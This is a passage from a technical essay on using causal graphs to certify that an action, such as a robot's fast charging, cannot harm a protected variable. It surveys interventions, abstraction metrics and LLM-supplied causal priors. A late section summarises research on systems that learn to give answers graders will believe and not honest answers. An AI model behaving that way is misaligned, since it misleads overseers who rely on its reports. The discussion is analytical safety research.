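An experimenter can also vary the causes of T by amounts too small to do harm. For this, the literature usually discusses soft interventions, such as using a heater to add 1 °C to whatever temperature the room would otherwise have had. A *hard* intervention would fix the room at 25 °C regardless of the weather. *Causal Discovery by Interventions via Integer Programming* (2024) recommends soft interventions where hard ones are impractical or unethical.

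Soft interventions can be as good as hard ones for learning which way causal arrows run. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) reports that both kinds can distinguish the same graphs when data from the undisturbed system are also available. Soft interventions sometimes do better when there are hidden common causes, and *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs from Hard Interventions* (2025) gives an example of two graphs that only soft interventions can tell apart. However, *Perturbation graphs, invariant prediction and causal relations in psychology* (2021) reports that the size of an effect is harder to determine with soft interventions, because other causes still act on the manipulated variable.

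In these results, "soft" means that a variable still responds to its causes, whether the change is small or large. The results also assume that any real effect shows up in the data, and small changes can violate that assumption in two ways.

One problem is noise, which can hide a small effect. Suppose someone warms the room by 1 °C on half of all days, which warms the fridge by 0.1 °C, while everything else that affects the fridge adds variation with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Detecting the difference with 80% probability at the 0.05 level takes about 1,570 warmed days and as many ordinary ones. Halving the change in the room would quadruple both numbers. In principle, more data can solve this problem.

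More data cannot reveal an effect that begins only above a threshold. Suppose the experimenter raises the charger current in steps:

| Charger current | Circuit load | Fridge power | Fridge temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 A | 10 A | on | 5 °C |
| 8 A | 14 A | on | 5 °C |
| 12 A | 18 A | on | 5 °C |
| 16 A (not tried) | 22 A | off | rises to 20 °C |

A straight line through the first three temperatures predicts 5 °C at 16 A, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that fast charging is safe. Smaller steps would not help, because the fridge is unaffected up to 14 A and the first step beyond that cuts its power. Increasing the current gradually would be safe if the analyst knew a limit on how much the temperature could change per ampere. With a limit of 0.5 °C, for instance, the fridge could be no warmer than 7 °C at 16 A. But no such limit applies here, because the breaker cuts the power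 all at once.

The same steps are more useful if the experimenter watches the load. It rises by one ampere for every ampere of charging, and there is reason to expect this to continue because the currents of appliances on one circuit add up. The predicted load for fast charging is therefore 22 A. This exceeds the 20 A marked on the breaker, so the experimenter can recognize the danger without bringing the load near that limit.

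Some methods limit the harm done by the experiments they learn from. *Constrained Causal Bayesian Optimization* (2023) looks for the best intervention that keeps the expected values of chosen variables within limits. Limiting the expected temperature gives vaccines only weak protection. If a setting tripped the breaker one time in ten, the fridge's expected temperature would be 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5 °C, which is within the limits, but the vaccines would spoil one time in ten.

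*Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (2026) presents a method meant to find the safe settings of a mobile network with few unsafe interventions. The method uses a causal graph to make a first estimate of the safe region, then chooses experiments by the information they should provide per unit of cost. The paper reports about ten times better sample efficiency, and almost no unsafe interventions where the first estimate was accurate. This is promising for systems that can recover from a brief failure, but in the storeroom a single unsafe intervention spoils the vaccines. The paper checks the causal graph by testing the independences it implies, but a graph without the link from load to power would pass that test on the storeroom's log.

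### Replicas and simulators

The remaining option is to run the dangerous experiment where it cannot affect the vaccines. Staff could move the fridge to another circuit and plug in a heater that draws the same 6 A in its place. Fast charging would then bring the original circuit to 22 A and trip the breaker without spoiling any vaccines. Staff could find the threshold by trying currents between 12 A and 16 A.

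The test shows that the charger affects the power supply, and the records of the fridge warming during defrosting are evidence for the last causal link, so fast charging would spoil the vaccines.

The conclusion depends on the dummy matching the fridge in every respect that affects the breaker. In the storeroom as described, the compressor draws a constant 6 A, so the heater is a perfect substitute. If the compressor instead drew 12 A for a moment at each start, slow charging would still be safe, with a peak load of 16 A. Charging at 12 A would pass the test with the dummy, where the load is 18 A, but would trip the breaker the next time the real compressor started and the load reached 24 A. Whether a replica is detailed enough therefore depends on which variables it has to reproduce.

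A backup battery could make a dummy unnecessary. If the real fridge stays on the circuit and the battery takes over when the breaker trips, the experimenter sees the trip while the vaccines stay cold. The test then includes the real compressor's surges. But the battery has to work, so its first trial should be with an empty fridge, and it must not charge from the same circuit, because that would add to the load.

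Testing in a simulator cannot harm the vaccines, but the results depend on the mechanisms its designers included. If they learned the fridge's behaviour from the storeroom's log, the simulated power would stay on at 16 A, but if they included the shared breaker and its rating, the simulator would show the trip. A simulator can therefore show the combined effects of many known links, but it cannot reveal a physical link that its designers left out. The dummy load can reveal one because the test uses the real circuit, where the breaker trips even if the experimenter did not know about it.

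## When the variables are too coarse for the new state

A log or an experiment can reveal a danger only if its variables distinguish the dangerous state from the safe ones. Suppose the storeroom's log records only whether something is charging, instead of the charger current. Fast charging then gets the same entry as slow charging, and the log already contains 3,000 such entries in which the fridge was cold. Anyone judging the fast setting by this log would wrongly think it familiar and harmless.

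A missing arrow between sufficiently detailed variables is easier to repair, because someone can draw it in. Here, an arrow from "charging" to the fridge would prevent a false certificate that charging doesn't affect the fridge. But the model would still make only one prediction for "charging: yes", which can't be right for both 4 A and 16 A.

### Two routes that must agree

A *causal abstraction* is a coarse causal model together with a map that says which detailed states each coarse state stands for. Let τ be this map, and let ω be a second map that turns detailed interventions into coarse ones. There are two ways to work out the coarse result of a detailed intervention i:

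1. Carry out i in the detailed model, then apply τ to the outcome.
2. Apply ω to i, then carry out the resulting intervention in the coarse model.

The abstraction is exact if the two routes agree for every allowed intervention:

τ(detailed outcome under do(i)) = coarse outcome under do(ω(i)).

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues gave an influential version of this requirement in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). Their *exact transformation* requires both routes to give the same probability distribution over coarse states.

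*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates the definition with 99 voters and two campaign advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for each vote, while the coarse model has only the vote totals of three groups and the name of the winning side. Running an advertisement has an obvious counterpart in the coarse model, but changing one person's vote does not, so the example allows interventions only on the advertisements. An exact transformation therefore guarantees nothing about interventions that are not allowed, and a novel state may well be one of them.

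Beckers and Halpern consider the definition too broad because a convenient choice of probabilities or of ω can hide a real difference between the models. Their stricter versions require the models to agree for each setting of the noise. They also derive ω from τ, so a detailed intervention has a coarse counterpart only if the detailed states it leaves possible map onto exactly the states that some coarse intervention leaves possible. The version they expect to be most useful, *constructive abstraction*, sorts the detailed variables into separate groups and turns each group into one coarse variable. It may also drop some detailed variables.

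The storeroom's two coarse variables are K and F. K is "yes" if the charger draws any current. F is "cold" if the fridge is between 2 °C and 8 °C and "warm" if it is hotter. In the coarse model, which is built from the log, F is always "cold".

| Detailed intervention | Intervene, then coarsen | Coarsen, then intervene | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(C = 4) | 5 °C, so cold | do(K = yes), so cold | yes |
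| do(C = 16) | 20 °C, so warm | do(K = yes), so cold | no |

### States with the same label and different effects

The second row fails because K gives the same label to two currents with different effects. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, state the general requirement, which they call the *abstract invariance condition*. Let F(v, u) be the result of applying every mechanism once to the detailed state v with noise u. For any two detailed states v and v′,

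if τ(v) = τ(v′), then τ(F(v, u)) = τ(F(v′, u)) for every u.

Detailed states that share a coarse value must have the same effects on the coarse variables. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a coarse model can answer every causal question correctly only if the detailed model meets this condition or is equivalent to one that does.

Their example is a simplified model of heart disease with two kinds of cholesterol, each either high or low. LDL raises the risk unless HDL is also high. The probability of disease is 0.9 with high LDL and low HDL, and 0.1 with the levels reversed. Total cholesterol is the same in both cases, so a model based on it cannot give the correct probability for both. In this model, LDL minus HDL satisfies the condition. The total and the difference each take three values, so the total fails because of which states it groups together, not because it has too few values.

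A novel state can break the condition even if the mechanisms stay the same. In the storeroom's log, "charging: yes" covers only currents close to 4 A, all of which leave the fridge cold, so the condition holds for every recorded state. Once someone uses the fast setting, the same label also covers 16 A. A novelty detector that monitored only K would not flag the new state, because K has been "yes" thousands of times.

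Even when the condition holds, a coarse model that matches the records can be wrong about interventions. Xia and Bareinboim prove this with a version of the causal hierarchy theorem for coarse variables.

Coarse variables can make predictions wrong without making a certificate false. Xia and Bareinboim use *cluster causal diagrams*, which draw an arrow from one group of variables to another whenever any member of the first has an arrow to any member of the second. If every detailed variable belongs to a group, each path between groups in the detailed graph has a corresponding path in the cluster diagram. In the storeroom, the groups could be the charger {C}, the circuit {L, W}, the air {R, M} and the fridge {T}. The path from charger to circuit to fridge remains, so the path test gives the right warning.

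Merging variables this way produces more false alarms. The air group has an arrow to the fridge because of R, so a small lamp over the hall thermometer would now count as a possible danger even though it changes only M. Some groupings also can't be used because they create loops. For example, grouping C with W would create one because the path C → L → W leaves the group and comes back. Most importantly, someone has to know the detailed arrows between groups before merging the variables. The method doesn't protect an analyst who learned the coarse graph from "yes or no" records.

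### How to measure an approximate abstraction

Few coarse models satisfy the exact requirement. The ideal gas law, for example, is useful even though slightly wrong about real gases. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) therefore measure how far apart the two routes are. They let the user choose the distance, which may weight some variables more than others. Most of the weight should go on the protected variable, because an average over fifty variables would make a spoiled fridge look like a small error.

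Let d(i, u) be the distance between the two results for a detailed intervention i and noise u. The worst-case error is the largest such distance:

worst-case error = max over i and u of d(i, u).

The other measure needs an *intervention distribution*, P(i | j), which is the probability that someone who carries out the coarse intervention j does so by means of i. The average error for j is

average error = sum over i of P(i | j) × E[d(i, u)],

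where E averages over the noise. Beckers and colleagues then take the largest of these averages over the coarse interventions. (In both measures, they match the noise of the two models in whatever way makes the error smallest.)

They average because people often use a coarse description so that they can ignore rare detailed cases. Someone who sets a room to 70 °F is not thinking of heating one corner to an extreme and freezing the rest so that the average is 70. If the heater has a fan, the air will probably mix, so the intervention distribution can give the strange cases very little weight.

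In the storeroom, suppose the distance is 0 if the two routes agree about the fridge and 1 if they disagree, and that 1% of charges are fast.

| | Share of charges | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Slow charging | 99% | 0 |
| Fast charging | 1% | 1 |
| Average error | | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 |
| Worst-case error | | 1 |
| Error in the novel state | | 1 |

An average error of 0.01, which would be only 0.15 °C as a temperature, describes a mixture of charges. It no longer applies once the robot has selected the fast setting, because that charge isn't a random draw from the mixture. A coarse model that predicted a 1% chance of a warm fridge would be right about the mixture, but under fast charging the true chance is 100%.

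The 1% is also an assumption, because the log contains no fast charges from which to estimate it. An analyst who took the shares from the log would give fast charging a probability of zero and get an average error of zero. Beckers and colleagues' definition rules this out by requiring a positive probability for every detailed intervention that the coarse one could stand for. But the analyst can still make that probability as small as they like, and the average error shrinks with it.

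For a protected variable, the worst-case error is the right measure in principle, but it has two weaknesses. It covers only the allowed interventions, so an analyst who did not know about the fast setting would calculate a worst-case error of 0. It can also be too strict to be useful, because almost any coarse model fails for some bizarre detailed state. A reasonable compromise is to take the worst case over a stated range. For example, "Charging at up to 14 A leaves the fridge cold" has a worst-case error of 0 in the storeroom, but it does not cover 16 A.

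### Testing the tests on simulated systems

These definitions leave open whether anyone can detect a bad abstraction in practice. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, July 2026) compared more than thirty metrics on ten systems whose correct coarse description is known. The systems include a gas of simulated particles described by the gas laws, a population of individual predators and prey described by two equations, a gene network, several electronic circuits, and the 6502 microprocessor. Each has at least one deliberately broken version, with a flaw such as a wrong equation, a wrong map or added noise. After rescaling, a good metric should score at most 0.10 on a correct abstraction and at least 0.15 on a broken one.

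Only metrics that compare the two routes under interventions reliably separated correct abstractions from broken ones. Metrics that check whether the coarse model reproduces the system's outputs, or that compare its sensitivity to inputs or the information it contains, were not reliable.

Méloux and colleagues also planted six errors that are hard or impossible to see without intervening. Their metric, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), averages the difference between the two routes over randomly sampled interventions. It also disturbs the variables that the coarse model leaves out, to check that they have no effect. (Méloux and colleagues call this a test of faithfulness, but it is unrelated to the faithfulness assumption about independences in data.) The table compares CAE with a version that omits this check and with interchange intervention accuracy, a metric developed for neural networks.

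| Planted error | Interchange accuracy | CAE, left-out variables undisturbed | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A left-out resource changes the final number of prey | missed | missed | found |
| The output also switches on when two left-out variables differ | missed | missed | found |
| An intermediate value is wrong, but a later step corrects for it | missed | found | found |
| The coarse model has a link that does not exist | found | found | found |
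| The coarse model is wrong only in a state that no input produces | found | found | found |
| The coarse model omits a real link | missed | found | found |

The fifth error most resembles fast charging. An intermediate variable can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, but the system's inputs only ever make it 0 or 2. The output should switch on at 2, but the broken model switches it on at 1, so ordinary operation would never reveal the mistake. The metrics detected it because computing them involves setting the variable to 1 directly and running the detailed system from there. This carries no risk in a simulation, but the equivalent test in the storeroom is to charge at 16 A.

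Disturbing the left-out variables made the two versions slightly harder to tell apart here, because it sometimes pushed the correct version into the same unreachable region and raised its score.

For most systems, about 30 sampled interventions were enough to distinguish the broken version from the correct one, though the gas needed more. The number of samples needed to find an error is proportional to 1/p, where p is the fraction of sampled interventions for which the coarse model is wrong. Méloux and colleagues confirmed this with small neural networks that rank the items in a list. The coarse model was wrong only when the first item was the smallest, and the number of samples needed grew in proportion to the length of the list.

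If each sample has a 1% chance of being a fast charge, 30 samples have only a 26% chance of including one, and it would take 299 samples to raise that chance to 95%. Sampling both charger settings equally often would give a 97% chance with five samples. How the samples are drawn therefore matters more than how many there are, and sampling by natural frequency is a poor choice when testing for the effects of a state that has been rare or absent.

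The study is good evidence that a metric must use interventions, but weaker evidence that a low CAE makes a coarse model safe to use. CAE is an average, so it has the weakness already described. The detection rates come from comparing repeated scores of a broken version with those of a correct one, but an analyst usually has a single model and no correct version to compare it with. Disturbing left-out variables was possible in at most two of the ten systems (the paper's appendices disagree about one of them), so the evidence for that step comes mainly from the first two planted errors.

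For several systems, including the gas and the microprocessor, the map τ also changes nothing, because the simulator outputs the pressure or the contents of a register and the metric compares those values directly. These systems provide little evidence about detailed states that share a label, since computing the metric never involves choosing between such states. Another gap, which Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, is that someone could make a map complicated enough to pass the test without explaining anything.

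The map for one of the study's circuits labels voltages between −0.5 and 0.5 V as 0 and those between 4.5 and 5.5 V as 1, and leaves all other voltages unlabeled. A coarse model built this way gives no answer for a voltage of 2.5 V, which is safer than a wrong answer. Similarly, the storeroom's log could record "charging: yes" only for currents near 4 A.

### Memory cells that disturb their neighbours

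Computer memory is a documented physical case. Programmers treat each memory address as holding its value until a program writes a new one there. In a causal graph of this model, no path leads from reading one address to the value stored at another, so by the path test, reading cannot change other data.

There is a path at the electrical level. In DRAM, the usual main memory of a computer, each cell stores one bit as charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes it, typically every 64 milliseconds. The cells lie in rows, and to read a cell the memory raises the voltage on a wire that runs along that cell's row. Kim, Daly and colleagues showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014) that switching this wire on and off many times between two refreshes makes cells in nearby rows leak faster, because neighbouring rows are electrically coupled. If a cell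 loses too much charge before its next refresh, its bit changes. They produced such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, from three major manufacturers.

Two coarse labels hide this link. The word "read" covers both a single access and a hundred thousand in quick succession, and a bit has the same value whether its cell is fully charged or has almost lost its charge. A program reads the same value from both cells at first, but different values shortly afterwards. Méloux and colleagues describe a criterion, *dynamic causal consistency*, that rules this out by requiring detailed states that share a label now to share one at the next step too.

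The programmer's model was accurate enough for decades of ordinary use, since few programs open one row so often in so short a time. It became less accurate as manufacturers packed cells more closely, although the addresses, values and instructions stayed the same. No one could have predicted the change by studying those variables alone. To rule it out, an engineer would have had to look at the capacitors and wires.

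### Checks that can reveal the mismatch

An analyst can test a coarse variable by choosing pairs of detailed states that share a label, setting the system to each in turn, and checking whether the coarse effects match. Méloux and colleagues report that neuroscientists and physicists have independently developed versions of this test. In the storeroom, the analyst would split "charging: yes" by current and compare the effect on the fridge at different settings.

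One pair of states can refute a coarse variable, but confirming one requires testing every pair. Comparing 3.8 A with 4.2 A, or even 4 A with 12 A, would show no difference. The result also depends on how the analyst splits the variable. Splitting charges by time of day would reveal nothing about the breaker, however many pairs the analyst tried. Knowing the detailed mechanism helps the analyst choose a split. For example, the breaker's rating in amperes is a good reason to split by current. If the dangerous states are too harmful to produce in the real circuit, the analyst can produce them in a replica.

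A *residual test* checks whether the coarse model's errors, or residuals, depend on a detail the model ignores. It needs no new experiments. If 30 of the log's 3,000 charges had been fast, the coarse model would have been wrong by 15 °C on those 30 and roughly right on the rest, and a plot of its errors against the current would have made the problem obvious. But the analyst needs a record of the current to make that plot. Méloux and colleagues included a residual test among their metrics, but used the coarse model's outputs in place of the inputs. This version would fail in the storeroom, because the coarse model's output is "cold" for every charge.

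Residual tests are also limited by the data. The real log contains no fast charges, so the residuals show no pattern. A later step can also cancel a detail's effect in every recorded case, as in the third planted error, where the output was right although the intermediate value was wrong. Checking the residuals of intermediate variables, such as the load and the power supply, catches some of these cases.

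The remaining check is to monitor the detailed state for novelty while the system runs on the coarse model. A monitor on the charger current would detect that 16 A is far outside the recorded range, even though K is still "yes". If the monitor reads the setting before the current flows, the robot can stop in time. This check is the most useful of the three for a state nobody has observed because, unlike the other two, it needs no example of the harm.

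The monitor's alarms mean only that the coarse label may no longer apply, and harmless charging at 10 A would also set it off. With hundreds of detailed variables, nearly every state is new in some respect, so people may start to ignore the alarms. A monitor that checks each variable separately would instead miss a dangerous combination of familiar readings, such as 12 A charging with the kettle on. Neither kind of monitor can detect a detail that no sensor records, such as the charge left in a memory cell.

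## Asking large pretrained models for missing causal links

The storeroom's log doesn't show the link from the circuit load to the fridge's power, but many people have written about similar links. Electricians' guides and appliance manuals explain that sockets in one room often share a circuit, and that an overload cuts the power to everything on it. A large language model (LLM) trained on such text might name the breaker when asked how a robot's charger could affect a fridge.

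The model would supply general knowledge. A list of variable names doesn't show whether this charger and this fridge share a circuit, so the model can only suggest a possible link, which someone then has to check at the fuse box. These suggestions serve as a *causal prior*, a belief about which links exist, formed before looking at the data. They can still be useful, because nothing in the log would prompt anyone to check.

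### Four ways of asking

The simplest way to get missing causal links from a pretrained model is to ask it about two variables at a time. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (Verma, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on *Asia*, a standard test graph about lung disease with eight variables and eight arrows. Both models found all eight arrows at nearly every setting. But GPT-3.5 drew about 33 arrows in total, and eight variables form only 28 pairs, so it must have drawn some links in both directions.

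Researchers can also ask a model for a whole causal graph. A method called LLM-BFS works outwards from causes to effects. It needs roughly one question per variable, so it remains practical for graphs with too many pairs to ask about one by one.

An LLM's opinion can also serve as a weight in a statistical method. Many discovery algorithms give each candidate graph a score, and the user can add a bonus for links that the LLM considers likely. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, object that the bonus and the score are on different scales. One common score, BIC, is

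log P(data | graph) − (k/2) log N

for a graph with k free parameters and N records. In the storeroom, the arrow from L to W does not improve the fit to the log at all, because the power is always on, but it adds at least one parameter. With 3,000 charges this costs ½ ln 3000 ≈ 4.0. An LLM that gives the link a probability of 0.9 contributes ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2, so the algorithm leaves the arrow out. Three million slow charges would raise the cost to about 7.5 without providing any evidence against the link.

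Finally, an LLM can propose links to be tested against data. In *DMCD* (KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 drafts a graph from the variables' names and descriptions. Statistical tests then compare the independences the draft implies with those in the data, and the LLM revises the draft where they disagree. In the storeroom, the draft might well include L → W. The tests would find no dependence between load and power and list the arrow as possibly spurious. The LLM could keep it, because the method's guidelines allow for weak statistical evidence, but it could also delete the one arrow that matters.

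If the LLM leaves a variable out of the draft, the final graph will also lack that variable and all its links. But DMCD does report variables that seem relevant and are missing from the data. If the log recorded only charger current and fridge temperature, that report might be the first mention of a breaker.

### Should a language model decide anything?

*Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery* (Tench and Demeester, 2026) reports that Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) found LLMs quite good at determining which of two variables is the cause. Zečević and colleagues (2023) raised an early objection, calling such models "causal parrots". *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (Li and Russo, 2026) cites the Zečević paper among those that found a gap between memorised answers and genuine causal reasoning.

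Wu and colleagues go further and argue that an LLM should never help determine whether a link exists or which way it points. One theoretical reason they give is that an LLM predicts each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal model computes each variable from its direct causes alone. Given the sentence "Because it rained, the ground is wet, causing people to walk carefully", the LLM uses the rain to predict the careful walking, even though the rain adds nothing once we know the ground is wet.

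This argument seems weak to me as stated, because the word-by-word formula holds for any text, including an electrician's correct account of a breaker.

It therefore cannot show that a model lacks causal knowledge. Wu and colleagues' other reasons are stronger. They report that LLMs' causal answers change with the word order of a text, the amount of irrelevant detail, and the distance between the two things in question. They also report that some published results look good partly because the prompts contained pieces of the true graph.

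One proposal is to let an LLM suggest where a search should look, but base every decision on a score computed from data. This reportedly speeds up the search and produces better graphs than either traditional or earlier LLM-based methods. It would not help in the storeroom, because a search using a score such as BIC would reject the arrow from load to power however often the LLM suggested it.

Tench and Demeester tested the two kinds of judgement separately on five graphs, using gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. On average, it judged the direction of a link correctly 93.3% of the time, but whether a causal relationship existed only 66.4% of the time. On a graph about property investment, the second figure was 43.9%, worse than a coin toss. Some of these errors may be harmless for a certificate. In a graph about patient monitoring, for example, an LLM might reasonably expect a kinked breathing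 tube to affect blood flow through the lungs, though the graph has no such link.

For a protected variable, judging whether a link exists matters more than judging its direction, because the path search can handle undirected links but cannot follow missing ones.

### Reciting the test graphs

An LLM may score well on a test graph because the graph appeared in its training text. Tench and Demeester checked this by giving gpt-5-nano only the name of each graph and asking for its arrows.

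| Graph | What gpt-5-nano returned |
|---|---|
| Asia | almost the whole graph, without one variable that combines two diseases |
| Sports | two of the 15 true arrows |
| Property | none of the true arrows |
| Alarm | an empty list |
| SimSUM | 20 variables, of which five matched the real ones |

*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests on GPT-4 that found more recall. Given only the name of the Alarm graph, GPT-4 listed its variables perfectly. Given the names and variables of Asia and two other small graphs, it drew every arrow correctly. On four graphs published after 2021, it scored zero on the same tests when the prompt contained none of the graph's arrows.

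Anyone with some medical knowledge would draw an arrow from smoking to lung cancer without having seen the Asia graph, so a high score does not show that a model has seen it. A score of zero does not show ignorance either, because LLM-BFS found nearly half the arrows in two of the four new graphs. A model that fails to recite a graph on request might still recite it when prompted differently.

KaPatel and colleagues found no sign that DMCD relied on recall. GPT-5.2 could not complete sentences from the papers that introduced the test data, or identify those papers from descriptions of the variables. When they replaced the variable names of a chemical plant with X₁, X₂ and so on and removed the descriptions, the F1 score fell from 0.21 to 0.07. When they used neutral names and reworded descriptions for climate data, the score went from 0.75 to 0.79.

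These results make word-for-word recall of the graphs unlikely, but they don't show that the model could work out an unfamiliar system, since a reworded description of sunlight or air humidity still refers to well-studied physics. For the vaccines, it makes no difference whether the LLM recalls a true link or infers it. But memorisation makes test scores a poor guide to systems that nobody has written about.

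A model may also be unable to use causal knowledge that appeared in its training text. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) tested whether seven models could classify sentences from medical abstracts as stating a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. Six of the models had trained on a collection that included about half the sentences. Their accuracy on those sentences was within 1.5 percentage points of their accuracy on new ones, and close to the 25% expected by chance. The seventh model was usually more than 95% confident but right only 33% of the time, which is a reason not to use a model's stated confidence as a prior weight. These were small, older models, and classifying a sentence is a different task from naming a link, so the results may not carry over to stronger systems.

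Researchers have proposed two remedies for tests that models have memorised. Li and Russo build random graphs from CauseNet, a database of causal relations, so that no model's training data can contain the whole graph, although it may contain each link. Srivastava and colleagues recommend taking graphs from scientific papers published after a model's training data ends, and repeating this as new models appear.

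### How many links the models miss

Srivastava and colleagues' four new graphs come from research on Alzheimer's disease, COVID-19 and bus delays in Sweden. The table shows recall for LLM-BFS, for PC, and for a hybrid that runs PC but keeps every link the LLM proposed. The last column is the hybrid's recall cubed, an estimate of how often it would find all three links of a path like C → L → W → T.

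| Graph | True arrows | LLM alone | PC alone | Hybrid | Hybrid finds a three-link path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, respiratory | 20 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 51% |
| Alzheimer's | 19 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 47% |
| Swedish buses | 10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 34% |
| COVID-19, complications | 138 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.03% |

The LLM alone would find such a path at most about 10% of the time. Even a model that identified each link with an independent probability of 0.9 would find all three links only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. The hybrid does clearly better on three of the graphs, but is far from good enough to support a certificate.

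On the respiratory graph, the hybrid found more arrows than the LLM and PC had found in total when used separately. This may be because the LLM's arrows helped PC orient links that it had detected but had pointed the wrong way or left undirected.

Some of the "missed" arrows may be debatable. The Alzheimer's graph, for example, includes every arrow that at least two of five experts accepted, and the experts disagreed considerably. But the test was easier than the storeroom example in one way. Where real data were unavailable, Srivastava and colleagues simulated them from smooth or piecewise-linear mechanisms with widely varying inputs, so few links would have stayed as inactive as the breaker's. The LLMs were from the GPT-4 era, and newer ones may miss fewer links.

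DMCD used a later model, and its recall varied widely. On the climate data, which have six variables, it found 99% of the arrows in a graph drawn by an expert, while no older method in the comparison found more than 57%. On the chemical plant, with 33 variables, it found 24%, and no other method exceeded 20%. KaPatel and colleagues suggest that general text covers weather better than industrial equipment. If so, the models will be weakest on specialised systems, where other sources of causal knowledge are also scarce. (KaPatel and colleagues work for a company that is developing DMCD as part of a product, and they took the other methods' scores from earlier papers instead of running them again.)

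### Adding links but never removing them

Missing a true causal link is more dangerous than including a spurious one, so it makes sense to let an LLM add suspected links to the graph but not remove any. Suppose a statistical method finds each true link with probability 0.6 and an LLM independently finds it with probability 0.9.

| Links kept in the graph | Chance of keeping each true link | Chance of keeping all three |
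|---|---|---|
| Those the statistical method finds | 0.60 | 22% |
| Those the LLM finds | 0.90 | 73% |
| Those either one finds | 0.96 | 88% |
| Those both find | 0.54 | 16% |

Letting the LLM rule out links would therefore be worse than not asking it at all. Srivastava and colleagues' experiments support this. They took pairs that the LLM had not linked and forced PC to leave them unlinked. As the share of such pairs rose from none to 75%, recall on the respiratory graph fell from 0.70 to 0.48. (The 0.70 is lower than the 0.80 reported for the hybrid elsewhere in the paper.) When experts on Swedish buses supplied the list of absent links instead, precision rose from 0.64 to 0.70 and recall stayed the same. People with good evidence can remove links safely, but an LLM's failure to propose a link is not good evidence that the link is absent.

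Several hybrid methods follow the opposite rule because they aim for an accurate graph overall. Li and Russo query an LLM five times, keep only the arrows it names every time, and then discard any for which the data show no link. In the storeroom, this method would discard L → W even if the LLM named it in all five answers. Requiring unanimity also loses true links, since if each answer includes a true link with independent probability 0.9, all five include it only 59% of the time. For a certificate, it would be better to keep a link that appears in any of the five answers, although repeated questions cannot reveal a link that the model has never learned.

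Tench and Demeester combine eight discovery algorithms and ask an expert, human or LLM, about links that only a minority of them found. The expert can reject these links but cannot propose new ones. This keeps some true links that a simple majority vote would discard. With a simulated expert, average recall rose from 0.40 with few questions to 0.59 with unlimited questions, while precision fell from 0.84 to 0.61. But a simpler method, which accepts any link found by at least one algorithm unless the link would create a loop, had higher recall even when the expert was right about 80% of the time. The simpler method is preferable for a protected variable, though neither method can recover a link that all eight algorithms missed.

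Adding links can reduce the number of certificates a graph provides. GPT-3.5's 33 arrows on Asia included every true one, but a graph that dense would rule out hardly any influence and so provide hardly any certificates. It helps to ask only about the links that a certificate depends on. The false certificate for fast charging relied on eight absent arrows, and the analyst could ask the LLM to suggest a physical route for each. One correct answer, that an overload trips the shared breaker, would stop the false certificate. If the LLM gives that answer with probability 0.9, the chance of success is 90%, compared with 73% if it had to supply all three links, because the analyst already has the other two.

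The analyst could also ask whether charging could affect the fridge by any route. Tench and Demeester's prompts allow for indirect causes in this way because deciding whether a link is direct requires considering every other variable. An indirect route matters as much as a direct one for the path test.

### Whether a model will report a link it has learned

An LLM might have learned about a causal link and still not mention it. Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that a sufficiently robust agent must have learned a causal model, but not that the agent will describe it accurately when asked.

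*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* examines whether training can guarantee honest answers. An answer is *honest* if it gives the value to which the system assigns the highest probability. People train the system by grading its answers, based only on what they can observe. The system can therefore earn full marks either by answering honestly or by giving whatever answer the graders would believe, which the paper calls being an *evaluation simulator*.

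Suppose the graders believe that the fridge has its own circuit, and every training question concerns slow charging. Both kinds of system answer "on" when asked whether the fridge has power, and the graders correctly mark this as right, so both get the same grades during training. When the question is about fast charging, an honest system that has learned about the breaker answers "off", while an evaluation simulator answers "on".

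The paper proves two results about systems that earn the best possible grades under every change in conditions that they are trained for:

- If the graders make mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every such system is an evaluation simulator.
- If the graders make no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This holds for any training method that has no preference among equally capable systems.

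The second result shows only that this may happen and gives no probability. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings as well as its answers. Neither result shows that any existing LLM withholds causal links.

The paper covers only questions about the values of variables and leaves questions about causal structure to later work. But we can turn many structural questions into questions about values, such as whether the fridge would have power under do(C = 16). The paper also assumes that the people and the system use the same variables. An analyst whose variables don't include a breaker can't ask about its state, so asking openly for possible routes is safer than asking a fixed list of questions.

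Only adding links limits the harm from a dishonest answer as well as from an ignorant one. If the LLM names the shared breaker, someone can check the wiring. If it names nothing, the graph stays the same, and the analyst has no more reason than before to certify that fast charging is safe.

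## Reaching a verdict when the graph is uncertain

Suppose a language model has suggested that the charger and the fridge share a circuit, but nobody has opened the fuse box yet. The analyst has two candidate graphs. In the first, the appliances have separate circuits and fast charging can't affect the vaccines. In the second, they share a circuit and fast charging is certain to spoil the vaccines. The analyst gives the first graph a weight of 0.95 and the second a weight of 0.05.

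More slow charging would not change these weights, because the power is equally likely to stay on under both graphs. The verdict on fast charging depends on how the analyst treats a 5% doubt that the log can't resolve.

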